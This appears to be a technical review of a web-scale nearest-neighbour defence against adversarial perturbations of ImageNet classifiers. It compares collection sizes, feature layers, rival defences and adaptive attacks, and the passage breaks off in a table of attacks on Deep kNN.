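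Random photographs must therefore be more useful than we would expect from their hashtags. Many people photograph a teapot without tagging it, and some tag a photograph "teapot" when it mainly shows a café. CBW-D also narrows the gap, because it gives little weight to neighbours that the classifier cannot place in any class.

Missing classes might account for part of the lead in small collections. A random sample of 1 million images would contain about 20,000 with a matching hashtag, an average of 20 per ImageNet class, and most of those would show common objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested how much the first few images of a class matter by storing 50 photographs for each of 9,999 animal and plant species, then adding photographs of one further species a few at a time. With no photographs of that species stored, the system found the right genus 35.2% of the time. Adding five to ten greatly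 improved its accuracy in naming the species. A random collection of 1 billion images would have far more than ten of most ImageNet classes, so missing classes cannot explain much of the lead at that size.

### Beyond a billion images

The straight-line relation cannot continue indefinitely. As the collection grows, a clean image's neighbours become more like it, and the classifier's predictions for them approach its prediction for the image itself. The classifier's own accuracy of 76.1% is therefore a rough ceiling. At 2.2 points per doubling, a Targeted collection of 50 billion images would exceed it, reaching about 80%.

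The results for the 50 billion All images suggest that the gains shrink before then. If Targeted's lead of 1 to 4 points over All holds for the settings in the main tables, an All collection of 1 billion images would classify 64% to 67% of clean images correctly, and 42% to 45% under the same-network attack. The 50 billion All images gave 67.6% and 42.7%. If so, storing 50 times as many images added 0.5 to 3.5 points on clean images and at most half a point under attack. Growth at the estimated rates would have added 12 points on clean images and 10 under attack.

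The published results are not enough to tell whether additional images help much less beyond 1 billion or whether the more compact features that Dubey and colleagues used for the largest collection cancelled most of the gain.

There is also reason to doubt that more images will always help against attacks. The search compares features from a ResNet-50, and the classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs. If the two were the same network, and the collection were dense enough to contain a photograph with almost the same features as the perturbed image, the classifier would probably mislabel that photograph in the same way. The defence therefore depends on such photographs being rare. Accuracy under attack was still rising at 1 billion images, so the size experiment did not reach this density.

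### The four collections compared

The table below gives the accuracies that Dubey and colleagues report for each collection at a relative perturbation size of 0.06. The last column is the accuracy under the same-network attack divided by the accuracy on clean images. This ratio separates robustness from accuracy on clean images, since a collection that gives higher accuracy on clean images will usually give higher accuracy on attacked images too.

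| Collection | Images | Clean | Same-network attack | Other-network attack | Share of clean accuracy kept (same-network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% | 68% |
| All | 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% | 63% |
| ImageNet training set | 1.28 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% | 61% |
| YFCC-100M (Flickr) | 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% | 50% |
| No defence | – | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5% |

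Larger collections did not always keep a larger share of their clean-image accuracy under attack. The Flickr collection is 78 times as large as the ImageNet training set. Its accuracy was 14.2 points higher on clean images but only 2.3 points higher under the same-network attack, so it kept a smaller share. The largest collection also kept a smaller share than a collection one-fiftieth its size.

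The share only approximates the fraction of correctly classified images that survive the attack, because a perturbation can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. It may also favour weak collections. A system that recognises only 47% of clean images probably gets mainly the easy ones right, and these may also be the hardest to disrupt. Counting the points lost to the attack favours weak collections even more, since they start with lower accuracy. By that measure, the ImageNet collection did best, losing 18.5 points, followed by Targeted with 21.9, All with 24.9 and Flickr, which came last by both measures, with 30.4.

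The weighting rule also affects the comparison. The table uses CBW-D, under which Targeted kept 68%. With uniform weighting, the shares were much closer together:

| Collection | Clean, UW | Same-network attack, UW | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 1 billion | 65.9% | 41.5% | 63% |
| All, 50 billion | 63.2% | 39.5% | 62% |
| ImageNet training set | 47.2% | 28.5% | 60% |

The All collection is 39,000 times as large as the ImageNet training set, yet it kept only about two points more of its clean accuracy under attack. With equal weights, then, the larger collections gave higher accuracy on attacked images mainly because they gave higher accuracy overall. Dubey and colleagues do not report results with equal weights for the Flickr collection.

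Besides size, the collections differ in their sources, in the features used for the 50 billion images and in the data used for the principal component analysis. The classifier was trained on the ImageNet photographs, so its stored predictions for them are probably more accurate than those for web images.

The comparison between Targeted and All at equal size is the cleanest of the paper's comparisons between collections, because both sets of images come from the same site. The paper does not explain Flickr's low share. Flickr photographs may match the ImageNet classes less closely, so a small shift in the query's features could bring in neighbours of other classes, but no experiment tests this.

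### Features can matter more than size

The ImageNet collection's low accuracy on clean images comes partly from the features. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, also classified ImageNet photographs by their neighbours in the ImageNet training set, using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy was 72.65%, compared with 47.1% for Dubey and colleagues. A linear classifier on the same features reached 76.01%.

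This 25.5-point gap is larger than the 21.0 points Dubey and colleagues gained by replacing the ImageNet collection with 1 billion Targeted images. The setup of Jia and colleagues reached higher clean accuracy with 1.28 million images than any of the web collections did in 2019.

Jia and colleagues used the features that feed the network's final layer, subtracted the average vector and scaled each vector to the same length. They used the photographs' true labels and gave closer neighbours more weight. Dubey and colleagues used features from an earlier layer, compressed them to 256 numbers, used the classifier's predictions as labels and did not weight neighbours by distance. The labels probably explain little of the gap, because a classifier is usually right about most of its own training images. The layer and the compression are more likely causes, although neither paper isolates their effects.

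Jia and colleagues did not test their system on adversarial images, and its advantage might disappear when images are perturbed. Dubey and colleagues found that features from later layers give higher accuracy, but that accuracy falls faster as the perturbation grows.

Geirhos and colleagues tested newer features and report that, with their best feature network, at least one of the 100 nearest neighbours from the ImageNet training set had the right label for about 98% of test images. Even a collection of 1.28 million images therefore almost always contains a relevant photograph. The remaining errors on clean images come mostly from how the system ranks and combines its neighbours.

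### Why more images bring the neighbours only slightly closer

The projection argument holds only if the collection contains photographs close to the query. As the collection grows, the nearest photographs get closer, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the set that photographs occupy, which is the number of independent ways photographs can vary.

Suppose that $N$ images are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional set of volume $V$. A small ball of radius $r$ around a query has a volume of $c_d r^d$, where $c_d$ is a constant, so on average it contains $N c_d r^d / V$ images. The nearest neighbour is typically at the radius where this number reaches one:

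$$r \approx \left(\frac{V}{c_d N}\right)^{1/d} \propto N^{-1/d}$$

On a line, where $d = 1$, doubling the number of images halves the distance to the nearest one. When $d = 40$, doubling shortens it by only 1.7%. The table shows what happens when a collection grows from 1.28 million to 50 billion images:

| Dimension $d$ | Reduction in distance, 1.28 million to 50 billion | Growth in the collection needed to halve the distance |
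|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 41% | 1 million times |
| 26 | 33% | 67 million times |
| 40 | 23% | 1.1 trillion times |
| 43 | 22% | 8.8 trillion times |

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $d$ for ImageNet. Their method uses the same relation in reverse, inferring the dimension from how quickly the distances to successive neighbours grow. If an image's $k$ nearest neighbours are at distances $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_k$, the estimate $m$ for that image follows from

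$$\frac{1}{m} = \frac{\ln(t_k/t_1) + \ln(t_k/t_2) + \dots + \ln(t_k/t_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

If an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated dimension is about 2. If they are at 0.90, 0.95 and 1, it is about 13. The second estimate is higher because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface in high dimensions, so the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away. The researchers combined the estimates across images by averaging their inverses.

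For ImageNet, the estimated dimension was 26 with $k = 3$, 38 with $k = 5$, and 43 with $k = 10$ or $k = 20$. A dimension of 40 is within this published range, but the lowest estimate would give a reduction of 33% instead of 23%. The same method gave 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10.

Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial photographs of basenjis, a breed of dog. A generative network made each picture from 128 numbers, and the researchers fixed all but 10 of these at zero, so the pictures could vary in at most 10 ways. The estimates settled around 10, though they were sensitive to $k$. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, and the researchers say its assumptions may not hold for natural photographs.

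Resolution also affects the estimated dimension. When Pope and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and looked at pairs of classes, they found dimensions of only 15 to 22. All their estimates use distances between pixels, whereas the defence compares feature vectors. They cite Ansuini and colleagues' finding that the dimension of a network's features decreases in its late layers. If the dimension is well below 40 for the features that the defence uses, additional images would bring the neighbours closer faster than one would predict from the pixel estimates.

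A high dimension also means that the 50 nearest neighbours are all at similar distances. With $d = 40$, the fiftieth is only about 10% farther away than the first.

The formula fits the pattern in the size experiment. Each doubling of the collection reduces the distance by the same proportion, so accuracy would rise by a fixed amount per doubling if it depended linearly on the logarithm of the distance. Even a small reduction can change the answer for a photograph near the border between two classes, where neighbours from both classes are almost equally far away. But for a photograph whose nearest stored image is far away, 50 billion images are not much better than 1 million.

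### Larger memories since 2019

Geirhos and colleagues later tested collections of up to about a billion images with modern features. They combined the ImageNet training set with part of JFT-3B, a Google image collection. They replaced JFT's own labels with labels from ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, and left out any image whose label did not correspond to an ImageNet class. The collection therefore resembles Targeted more than All, except that they selected the images with a classifier instead of hashtags.

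The error on ImageNet was still falling at the largest size. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each of two DinoV2 networks, a large one with 300 million weights and a small one with 21 million. For the large network, the curve is

$$\log_{10}(\text{error in \%}) = 2.0704 - 0.9434\,\log_{10}(\log_{10} N)$$

The two curves give these error rates:

| Images stored | Large network | Small network |
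|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| 1 million | 21.7% | 29.3% |
| 10 million | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| 100 million | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| 1 billion | 14.8% | 18.8% |

The gains shrink as the collection grows. For the large network, going from 1 million to 10 million images cuts error by 2.9 points, while going from 100 million to 1 billion cuts it by 1.7 points (about half a point per doubling). This does not necessarily conflict with the fixed gain that Dubey and colleagues found, because the curve between 1 million and 1 billion images bends so slightly that it would be hard to tell from a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale for collection size.

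A better network can make up for a smaller collection. With ImageNet photographs in the store, the small network needed all 1.28 million to match the large one with about 70,000. The collection's content also matters. With the whole ImageNet training set, the large network's error was 16.4%, a level the fitted curve reaches only at slightly more than 100 million images. The comparison is rough because the curve is a fit, but it suggests that 1 million carefully labelled photographs from the same source as the test set can work as well as 100 million from elsewhere.

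Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the larger store helps with pictures unlike the ImageNet photographs. They compared it with a store of ImageNet photographs alone, and with a linear classifier trained on the same features:

| Test set | ImageNet store | JFT store | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 58.8% | 61.1% | 71.3% |
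| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 62.8% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.5% | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set) | 75.6% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-ReaL (the original photographs with corrected labels) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.5% |

The larger store did better on all five sets, with by far the largest gains on renditions and drawings. The ImageNet training set contains few of these, whereas a broad web collection probably has many. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-A, where the linear classifier remained 10 points ahead.

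These results concern a different kind of robustness from the one the defence needs. The paper that introduced ImageNet-A calls its pictures "natural adversarial examples", but they are unmodified photographs, without any change computed to make a classifier mislabel them.

Recent studies that attack neighbour searches use much smaller collections. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* searched 15,000 images. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) tested a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training image. On 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), it had higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training. It was also more robust than almost all of 69 leading adversarially trained networks when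 the perturbations differed slightly from those used to train the networks.

Hagai and Weiss also prove that, under certain assumptions, this classifier resists any small perturbation of its training images. The basic reason is that the original photograph remains the nearest if it is in the collection and every other stored image is more than twice the length of the perturbation away from it. A web-scale defence rarely has this protection, because its collection usually doesn't contain the original photograph. It depends on other photographs of the same kind of object, and the nearest of these gets closer only slowly as the collection grows.

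## Results against attackers who do not know about the search

At a relative perturbation size of 0.06, the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 3.8% under the same-network attack and to 4.6% under the other-network attack. The best version of the web-scale defence (1 billion Targeted images, CBW-D weighting) is 46.2% and 58.7% accurate against these attacks, respectively. On clean images, its accuracy is 68.1%, 8 points below the undefended network's.

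The loss of accuracy on clean images matters if adversarial images are rare. If a fraction $p$ of incoming images carry a same-network perturbation, overall accuracy, in per cent, is $76.1 - 72.3p$ without the defence and $68.1 - 21.9p$ with it, so the defence improves overall accuracy only when $p$ exceeds 0.16. For other-network perturbations the threshold is 0.13. If one upload in a thousand is adversarial, the defence causes far more mistakes than it prevents, though it may still be worth having if those few uploads cause most of the harm.

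### Comparison with other defences

Dubey and colleagues compare their results with those of six earlier defences. The table below shows five of them, and the sixth is Zhao and Cho's retrieval-augmented network.

| Defence | Clean | Same-network attack | Other-network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Web-scale search (Targeted, 1 billion images) | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
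| Crop ensemble | 65.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 63.5% | 33.8% | 59.7% |
| Image quilting | 41.4% | 37.9% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 55.7% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | – | – | 5.1% |

The first three competing defences come from Guo and colleagues and change the image before classification. The crop ensemble cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of the image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Cropping and enlarging shift and stretch the perturbation, which the attacker fitted to exact pixel positions.

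Total-variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest image $z$ that agrees with the rest of the received image $x$:

$$\min_z \; \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0.50, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.56 has a total variation of 0.18, while a flat row has none. An edge that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 whether it is sharp or gradual. The method therefore flattens small ripples, including many perturbations, and mostly preserves edges.

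Image quilting rebuilds the received image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For each patch, it finds similar ones among 1 million patches from unperturbed photographs and pastes one in. Dubey and colleagues point out that this is also a nearest-neighbour defence, applied to patches instead of whole images. Patches are much easier to match closely, since each has only 75 pixel values.

The last two defences change how the network is trained. Adversarial logit pairing (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trains the network to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial version. Ensemble adversarial training, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, also trains the network on adversarial images computed on several other networks.

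Dubey and colleagues conclude that their defence is at least as effective as the alternatives. Under the same-network attack, it leads the crop ensemble by only 0.6 points. Under the other-network attack, quilting is 3.1 points ahead of it and total-variation minimisation is 1 point ahead. The search has the highest clean accuracy of all the defences, but the crop ensemble comes close without an image collection, though it needs 30 passes through the classifier.

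In the quilting row, accuracy is 61.8% on attacked images and 41.4% on clean ones. A perturbation should not make a classifier 20 points better, so the two figures probably come from different networks. Guo and colleagues found that quilting badly hurt a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. After they retrained a ResNet-50 on quilted photographs, it classified 70.1% of clean images correctly, and 65.6% under an iterated FGSM attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. If the 61.8% also comes from a retrained network, quilting's lead over the search is probably a benefit of retraining. That lead also depends on the attacker not having the retrained network. When Guo and colleagues computed the perturbations on that network, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

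Retraining and combining defences had already given better results than any in the table. Guo and colleagues combined cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting with Inception-v4, a larger network. It correctly classified 75.1% of clean images and 71.5% of images attacked with iterated FGSM. The attack images were generated using an ordinary ResNet-50, with perturbations also at a relative size of 0.06.

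The rows for the two trained defences are harder to interpret. The 27.9% for logit pairing is exactly the figure that Kannan and colleagues report for a different test, in which targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 network could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. That can amount to a relative size of about 0.12 for an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5. The 5.1% for ensemble training matches the 5.07% that Guo and colleagues measured with perturbations computed on the ensemble-trained network itself, but the table lists it under perturbations computed on another network. Kannan and colleagues cite 66.6% as the published accuracy of ensemble training against transferred perturbations. If Dubey and colleagues took these figures from the earlier papers, the table cannot show how the search compares with trained networks.

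### What later tests did to the rival defences

The three image transformations failed as soon as attackers took them into account. Athalye and colleagues, whose BPDA attack had also defeated PixelDefend, attacked them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an Inception-v3 classifier. Cropping is random, so a perturbation that works for one crop may fail for the next. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over many random transformations $t$, a technique called expectation over transformation:

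$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

Total-variation minimisation and quilting are random and lack a usable gradient, so the attack on them combined the averaging with BPDA. With perturbations of relative size 0.01, a sixth of that in the table, accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every image received the wrong label the attackers had chosen.

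This is consistent with the table, whose attackers ignore the transformation, but it shows that a good score there is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts. Athalye and colleagues note, however, that quilting may hold up better against someone who does not know exactly how it works. The same could be true of a search whose image collection is secret.

Other work came to similar conclusions about total-variation minimisation. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) compared six defences that clean the image before it is classified. After 50 rounds of BPDA, the classifier's accuracy was below 5% with five of them, including total-variation minimisation. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) found that total-variation minimisation also fails against large changes concentrated in one part of the picture, because it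 removes only small variations.

A standard attack defeated logit pairing when it ran for more steps. Kannan and colleagues had tested with at most ten. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same limit of 16/255 per pixel value. The networks Kannan and colleagues had released classified 0.6% of images correctly under a targeted attack and 0.1% under an untargeted one. Logit pairing had sometimes made the loss around an image more uneven, so the attack needed more steps to succeed, but the network was no more robust. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result and said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

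The web-scale defence was also tested against ten-step attacks. Extra steps may barely strengthen a transferred perturbation, since they fit it more closely to the network the attacker used to compute it. But ResNet-50 without the defence classified 3.8% of images correctly under an attack computed on that same network, which suggests that the attack could have been stronger.

Kannan and colleagues lowered the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1% by transferring perturbations computed on their own logit-paired network. They suspect that these perturbations were so effective because the source network had been trained on multi-step attacks, and they recommend such networks for testing transferred perturbations on ImageNet. Dubey and colleagues computed their perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-18, so the search's 58.7% accuracy may be higher than it would have been against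 the best transferred attack available at the time.

### Which layer to search with

Dubey and colleagues ran the search with features taken after the third, seventh, thirteenth and fourteenth of the ResNet-50's 16 blocks. In each case they searched 1 billion Targeted images and tested relative perturbation sizes up to 0.1. Later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but earlier layers lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew. They found the same pattern with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

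They presume that early features resist better because the perturbation has barely changed them yet. PGD selects pixel changes for their effect on the network's final output, so it favours changes that grow through the layers. If each block enlarged the change by a hypothetical 20%, it would be 1.7 times its original size after three blocks and 12.8 times after fourteen.

Early features are worse at finding the right photographs because they mostly describe colours, edges and textures in small areas. A photograph of a white teapot in front of a brick wall may match other photographs of brick walls better than it matches one of a blue teapot on a table. By the fourteenth block, the network has combined these details into features that help it tell classes apart.

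The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. Even after averaging, the features from the third block record where things are in the picture, while those from the fourteenth do not. Compressing the features to 256 numbers also shrinks them by different factors: 49 for the third block, 98 for the seventh, 64 for the thirteenth and only 8 for the fourteenth. Some of the early layers' lower accuracy may come from this compression.

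Dubey and colleagues chose the fourteenth block for the main experiments because of its higher accuracy. They suggest that future systems combine features or neighbours from several depths. An attacker would then also have to disturb the early features, which is harder with a small perturbation, and the late features would keep accuracy on clean images high.

### Why the perturbations lose so much strength

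A perturbation can lower accuracy only by changing which neighbours the search returns. Compared with clean images, same-network perturbations lowered accuracy by 21.9 points and other-network perturbations by 9.4 points. There are four possible explanations for why accuracy did not fall further.

Whether the search blocks gradients does not matter in these experiments, because the attackers use the gradient of the classifier without the search, which is intact. The resulting perturbations defeat that classifier almost completely. A blocked gradient would matter only in an attack on the whole system.

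The results do not fit Dubey and colleagues' explanation that the search returns the image to the manifold. If the search removed whatever lies off the manifold, two perturbations of equal length that both lie mostly off it should do about equal damage. Without a defence, the two attacks leave accuracies within 0.8 points of each other, but with the search the gap is 12.5 points. The perturbation from the ResNet-50 is much more effective against the search, presumably because the search also uses features from a ResNet-50.

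The retrieved images also suggest that the projection is incomplete. Dubey and colleagues found wrong but similar labels among the neighbours. In those cases the search had returned natural photographs, as the manifold argument requires, but from the wrong part of the manifold. Their illustration shows the five nearest Flickr pictures for only one photograph, at relative perturbation sizes of 0, 0.04 and 0.08, which is not enough to tell how often the neighbours change.

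The paper does not report a simple control test with random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation. A projection onto the manifold should remove both equally well. If the search lost almost no accuracy with the noise but 22 points with the perturbation, the direction of the change would matter more than how far it moves the image from the manifold.

The third explanation, that the attack has the wrong goal, fits the evidence better. PGD raises the classifier's loss, and it can do this by exploiting the two blocks and final layer that come after the features used in the search, without moving the feature vector closer to photographs of another class. The principal component analysis may also remove some of the perturbation's effect on the features, because it discards directions in which ordinary images differ little. This compression would itself be a kind of projection,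 so the manifold explanation may be partly right even if the search contributes little to the projection.

If the defence resists these attacks because they pursue the wrong goal, a perturbation should do more harm when the search network resembles the attacked network and when the search uses a layer closer to the output. The gap between the two attacks fits the first prediction, and the layer experiment fits the second. The gap is not conclusive, because the ResNet-50 perturbation may simply be stronger. Both attacks push the bare classifier's accuracy close to zero, where a large difference in strength can go unnoticed. Repeating the same-network attack with search features from a network of a different design would help. If accuracy rose from 46.2% towards 58.7%, the shared features would account for most of the gap. Dubey and colleagues recommend making the search network and the attacked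 network less alike.

The last candidate is the averaging over 50 neighbours. Suppose a perturbation leaves 40% of the neighbours in the right class and scatters the others evenly over six wrong ones. A single neighbour then gives the right class 40% of the time, but a vote among 50 almost always does. If the other 60% all belong to one wrong class, the vote is usually wrong.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Accuracy rose with the number of neighbours until about 50, and the crop ensemble, which averages 30 predictions without search, did nearly as well under the same-network attack. Blending probabilities does not seem to be essential. Under the other-network attack, with uniform weights and the Targeted collection, averaging them gave 56.8% and counting one vote per neighbour gave 55.4%. But averaging works the same way for every attack and layer, so it cannot by itself explain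 why the damage differs between them. Results for a single neighbour, or the share of neighbours with the right class before and after the attack, would show how much averaging contributes.

The perturbations seem to fail mainly because they target the classifier's output and only partly carry over to the search features, and because the vote among neighbours corrects many of the smaller shifts. If so, the 46.2% reflects how poorly one attack suits this defence, and an attack with a different goal could produce a different result.

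### Errors between similar classes

Dubey and colleagues argue that even these accuracies overstate the attacker's success. Many of the remaining errors replace a label with a closely related one, such as "golden retriever" with "labrador", which does not help an attacker who wants an objectionable picture to pass as harmless. They base this claim on inspecting neighbours and do not report how many errors are of this kind.

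Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted such errors for classifiers without a search. They took 19,025 photographs that seven different networks all classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network at a time and tested them on the others. The attacks aimed at a chosen class, but the count covers any wrong answer. Of the 289,244 adversarial images that fooled another network, 71% received one of the five labels that had seemed most likely for the unperturbed photograph. (The paper's text counts 215,717 such images, which would be 75%.)

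They also checked whether the wrong label belonged to the same group of classes as the right one. The last column shows how often this would happen if the wrong label were chosen at random from the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stay in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
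| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Transferred perturbations thus tend to produce labels similar to the correct ones, as Dubey and colleagues say. The effect is strongest for animals, especially dogs, which have far more classes than other animals. Ozbulak and colleagues found much lower rates of such errors for man-made objects. A filter for weapons or forged documents may therefore make fewer harmless errors than the example of the two retrievers suggests. If a rule treats similar classes differently, as it might real and toy pistols, an attacker needs only a small error.

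The argument also applies to the classifier without a defence. If 71% of errors were mild in both systems under the other-network attack, about 28% of images would get a seriously wrong label without the defence and 12% with it. The defence would still prevent more than half of the serious errors, but its benefit would be 16 percentage points instead of 54. These figures are rough, because Ozbulak and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, up to 38/255 per pixel value, and did not test a search.

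A targeted attack would be a more direct test, and Dubey and colleagues call a randomly chosen target class more realistic. Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet for the same reason. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted ones. Dubey and colleagues reported untargeted attacks, which are harder to resist.

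The attacker in the paper's example can use any harmless label, which is harder than causing any error but easier than forcing one particular label. To measure the risk, one would divide the classes into objectionable and harmless ones and count how often a perturbation moves a picture from the first group to the second. The errors in the existing experiments are mild, but the attacks were not aimed at causing worse ones, so the results do not show that an attacker who tried to pass off an objectionable picture as harmless would fail.

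## Attacks aimed at the neighbour search

The main tests of the web-scale defence use attackers who ignore the search, and their perturbations only partly carry over to the search features. An attacker with full knowledge can aim at those features directly. Dubey and colleagues built two such attacks, in which the attacker has the classifier, the feature network and the same 1 billion Targeted images that the defence searches.

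### Two attacks that use the neighbours

The prediction attack, PGD-PR, combines the classifier's loss on the photograph with its loss on the photograph's 50 nearest neighbours. Its update rule is

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left[\nabla_x L(h(x),y) + \gamma \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \nabla_{x'} L(h(x'),y)\right]$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the true class and $N(x)$ the set of neighbours. The factor $\gamma$ is 0.05, so the 50 neighbours together have a weight of 2.5, against 1 for the photograph.

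The feature-space attack, PGD-FS, leaves out the classifier's loss. It tries to increase the distance between the photograph's feature vector $g(x)$ and those of its neighbours:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left[\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \nabla_{x'} \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This attack disturbs the search more directly than the retrieval attack of Zhao and Cho, which perturbs the image to fool a plain classifier and disturbs the search only as a side effect. It also needs no gradient approximation.

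Both attacks repeat their update ten times. Dubey and colleagues say that PGD-PR retrieves the neighbours once, before the first step, and then reuses them. PGD-FS appears to do the same.

They plot accuracy against perturbation size for plain PGD and the two new attacks but don't give the numbers. They conclude that the defence has only limited robustness when the attacker has the same collection, and in their introduction they make the stronger claim that it breaks.

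### What the printed rules would do

Both formulas take the gradient with respect to the neighbours' pixels ($\nabla_{x'}$), although the attacker can change only the photograph. Attacks that followed the formulas literally would behave oddly.

In PGD-PR, the sum over the neighbours does not depend on the photograph's current pixels, so it adds the same pattern at every step. Adding that pattern to the stored photographs would raise the classifier's loss, but the teapots in them may be in other positions and sizes. Taking the gradient with respect to the photograph instead makes the sum zero, because the loss on a fixed neighbour does not depend on the photograph, and the attack becomes ordinary PGD. Neither version steers the photograph towards different neighbours.

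The PGD-FS formula, as printed, can move the photograph towards a neighbour instead of away from it. Suppose the feature is a single number equal to the image's only pixel, with the photograph at 1.0 and a neighbour at 1.2. The printed gradient is taken with respect to the neighbour, and it is positive because raising the neighbour's value increases the squared distance. Adding it to the photograph raises the photograph's value towards the neighbour's. The gradient with respect to the photograph is negative, so adding it moves the photograph away.

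The formula is probably a misprint. If the attack had pulled photographs towards their own neighbours, it would hardly have damaged the defence. With the gradient taken at the photograph, the sum becomes

$$2K \, J(x)^\top \left(g(x) - \bar g\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the neighbours' feature vectors and the matrix $J(x)$ describes how each feature changes with each pixel. PGD-FS then pushes the photograph's features straight away from the average of its original neighbours.

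### How demanding these tests were

Moving an image away from its nearest neighbours is a poor way to change its label. The Targeted collection has 1 billion images for 1,000 classes, or about 1 million per class. If the attack replaces 50 neighbouring images of teapots with 50 other teapot images, the label stays the same.

The five stored images in the earlier two-number example show the difference. With K = 3, the new image at (1.0, 1.0) has neighbours A, B and C, which give the label "cat". Their average is (1.03, 0.93), so an attack like PGD-FS pushes the image away from that average, up and to the left. After a move of length 1.12 to (0.5, 2.0), the neighbours are still A, B and C. A slightly shorter move of 1.08 towards the dog E, to (2.0, 0.6), makes C, A and E the nearest and changes the label to "dog".

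An attacker with full knowledge would therefore choose a wrong class and move the image towards that class's photographs. PGD-FS does not target a class, and it keeps moving the image away from the original 50 neighbours even after others have replaced them and they no longer affect the result. Repeating the search at each step would fix the problem of outdated neighbours and add little time, since a search takes milliseconds.

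Ten steps are also few for an attack, and the logit-pairing defence looked much better under ten steps than under the 1,000 that Engstrom and colleagues used. Neither attack uses the CBW-D weights. A full-knowledge attacker could exploit them by aiming for photographs that the classifier labels with great confidence, because these count most in the average.

The finding that the defence fails against a full-knowledge attacker holds despite these weaknesses, because a better attack could only lower the defence's accuracy further. But the weaknesses mean that withstanding PGD-FS is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

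### Attacks that choose their guide images

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, developed an attack with a target class against Deep kNN. This defence, by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, searches for neighbours at every layer of a network and adds up their votes.

The attack picks $m$ stored images of one wrong class, called guide images, and moves the input's features towards theirs. Getting close to a guide image matters only until it becomes one of the K nearest, so the attack puts each distance through a sigmoid, a smooth version of a step from 0 to 1. For a search on a single layer, with feature function $f$, it solves

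$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma\left(\lVert f(x_i) - f(x+\delta) \rVert_2 - \eta\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

while limiting the size of the perturbation $\delta$. Here $\eta$ is a typical distance from an image to its K-th neighbour. A guide image 0.5 inside this threshold contributes 0.12 to the sum, one 0.5 outside contributes 0.88, and one 2 outside contributes almost exactly 1. The gradient is largest near the threshold, so the attack concentrates on the guide images that are about to enter or leave the neighbour list.

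Papernot and McDaniel had designed an attack against their own defence, and the researchers ran it for comparison. It alters an image to match the first-layer features of a single image from another class. The table shows the results on MNIST digits with K = 75.

| Attack on Deep kNN | Accuracy | Average length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – |
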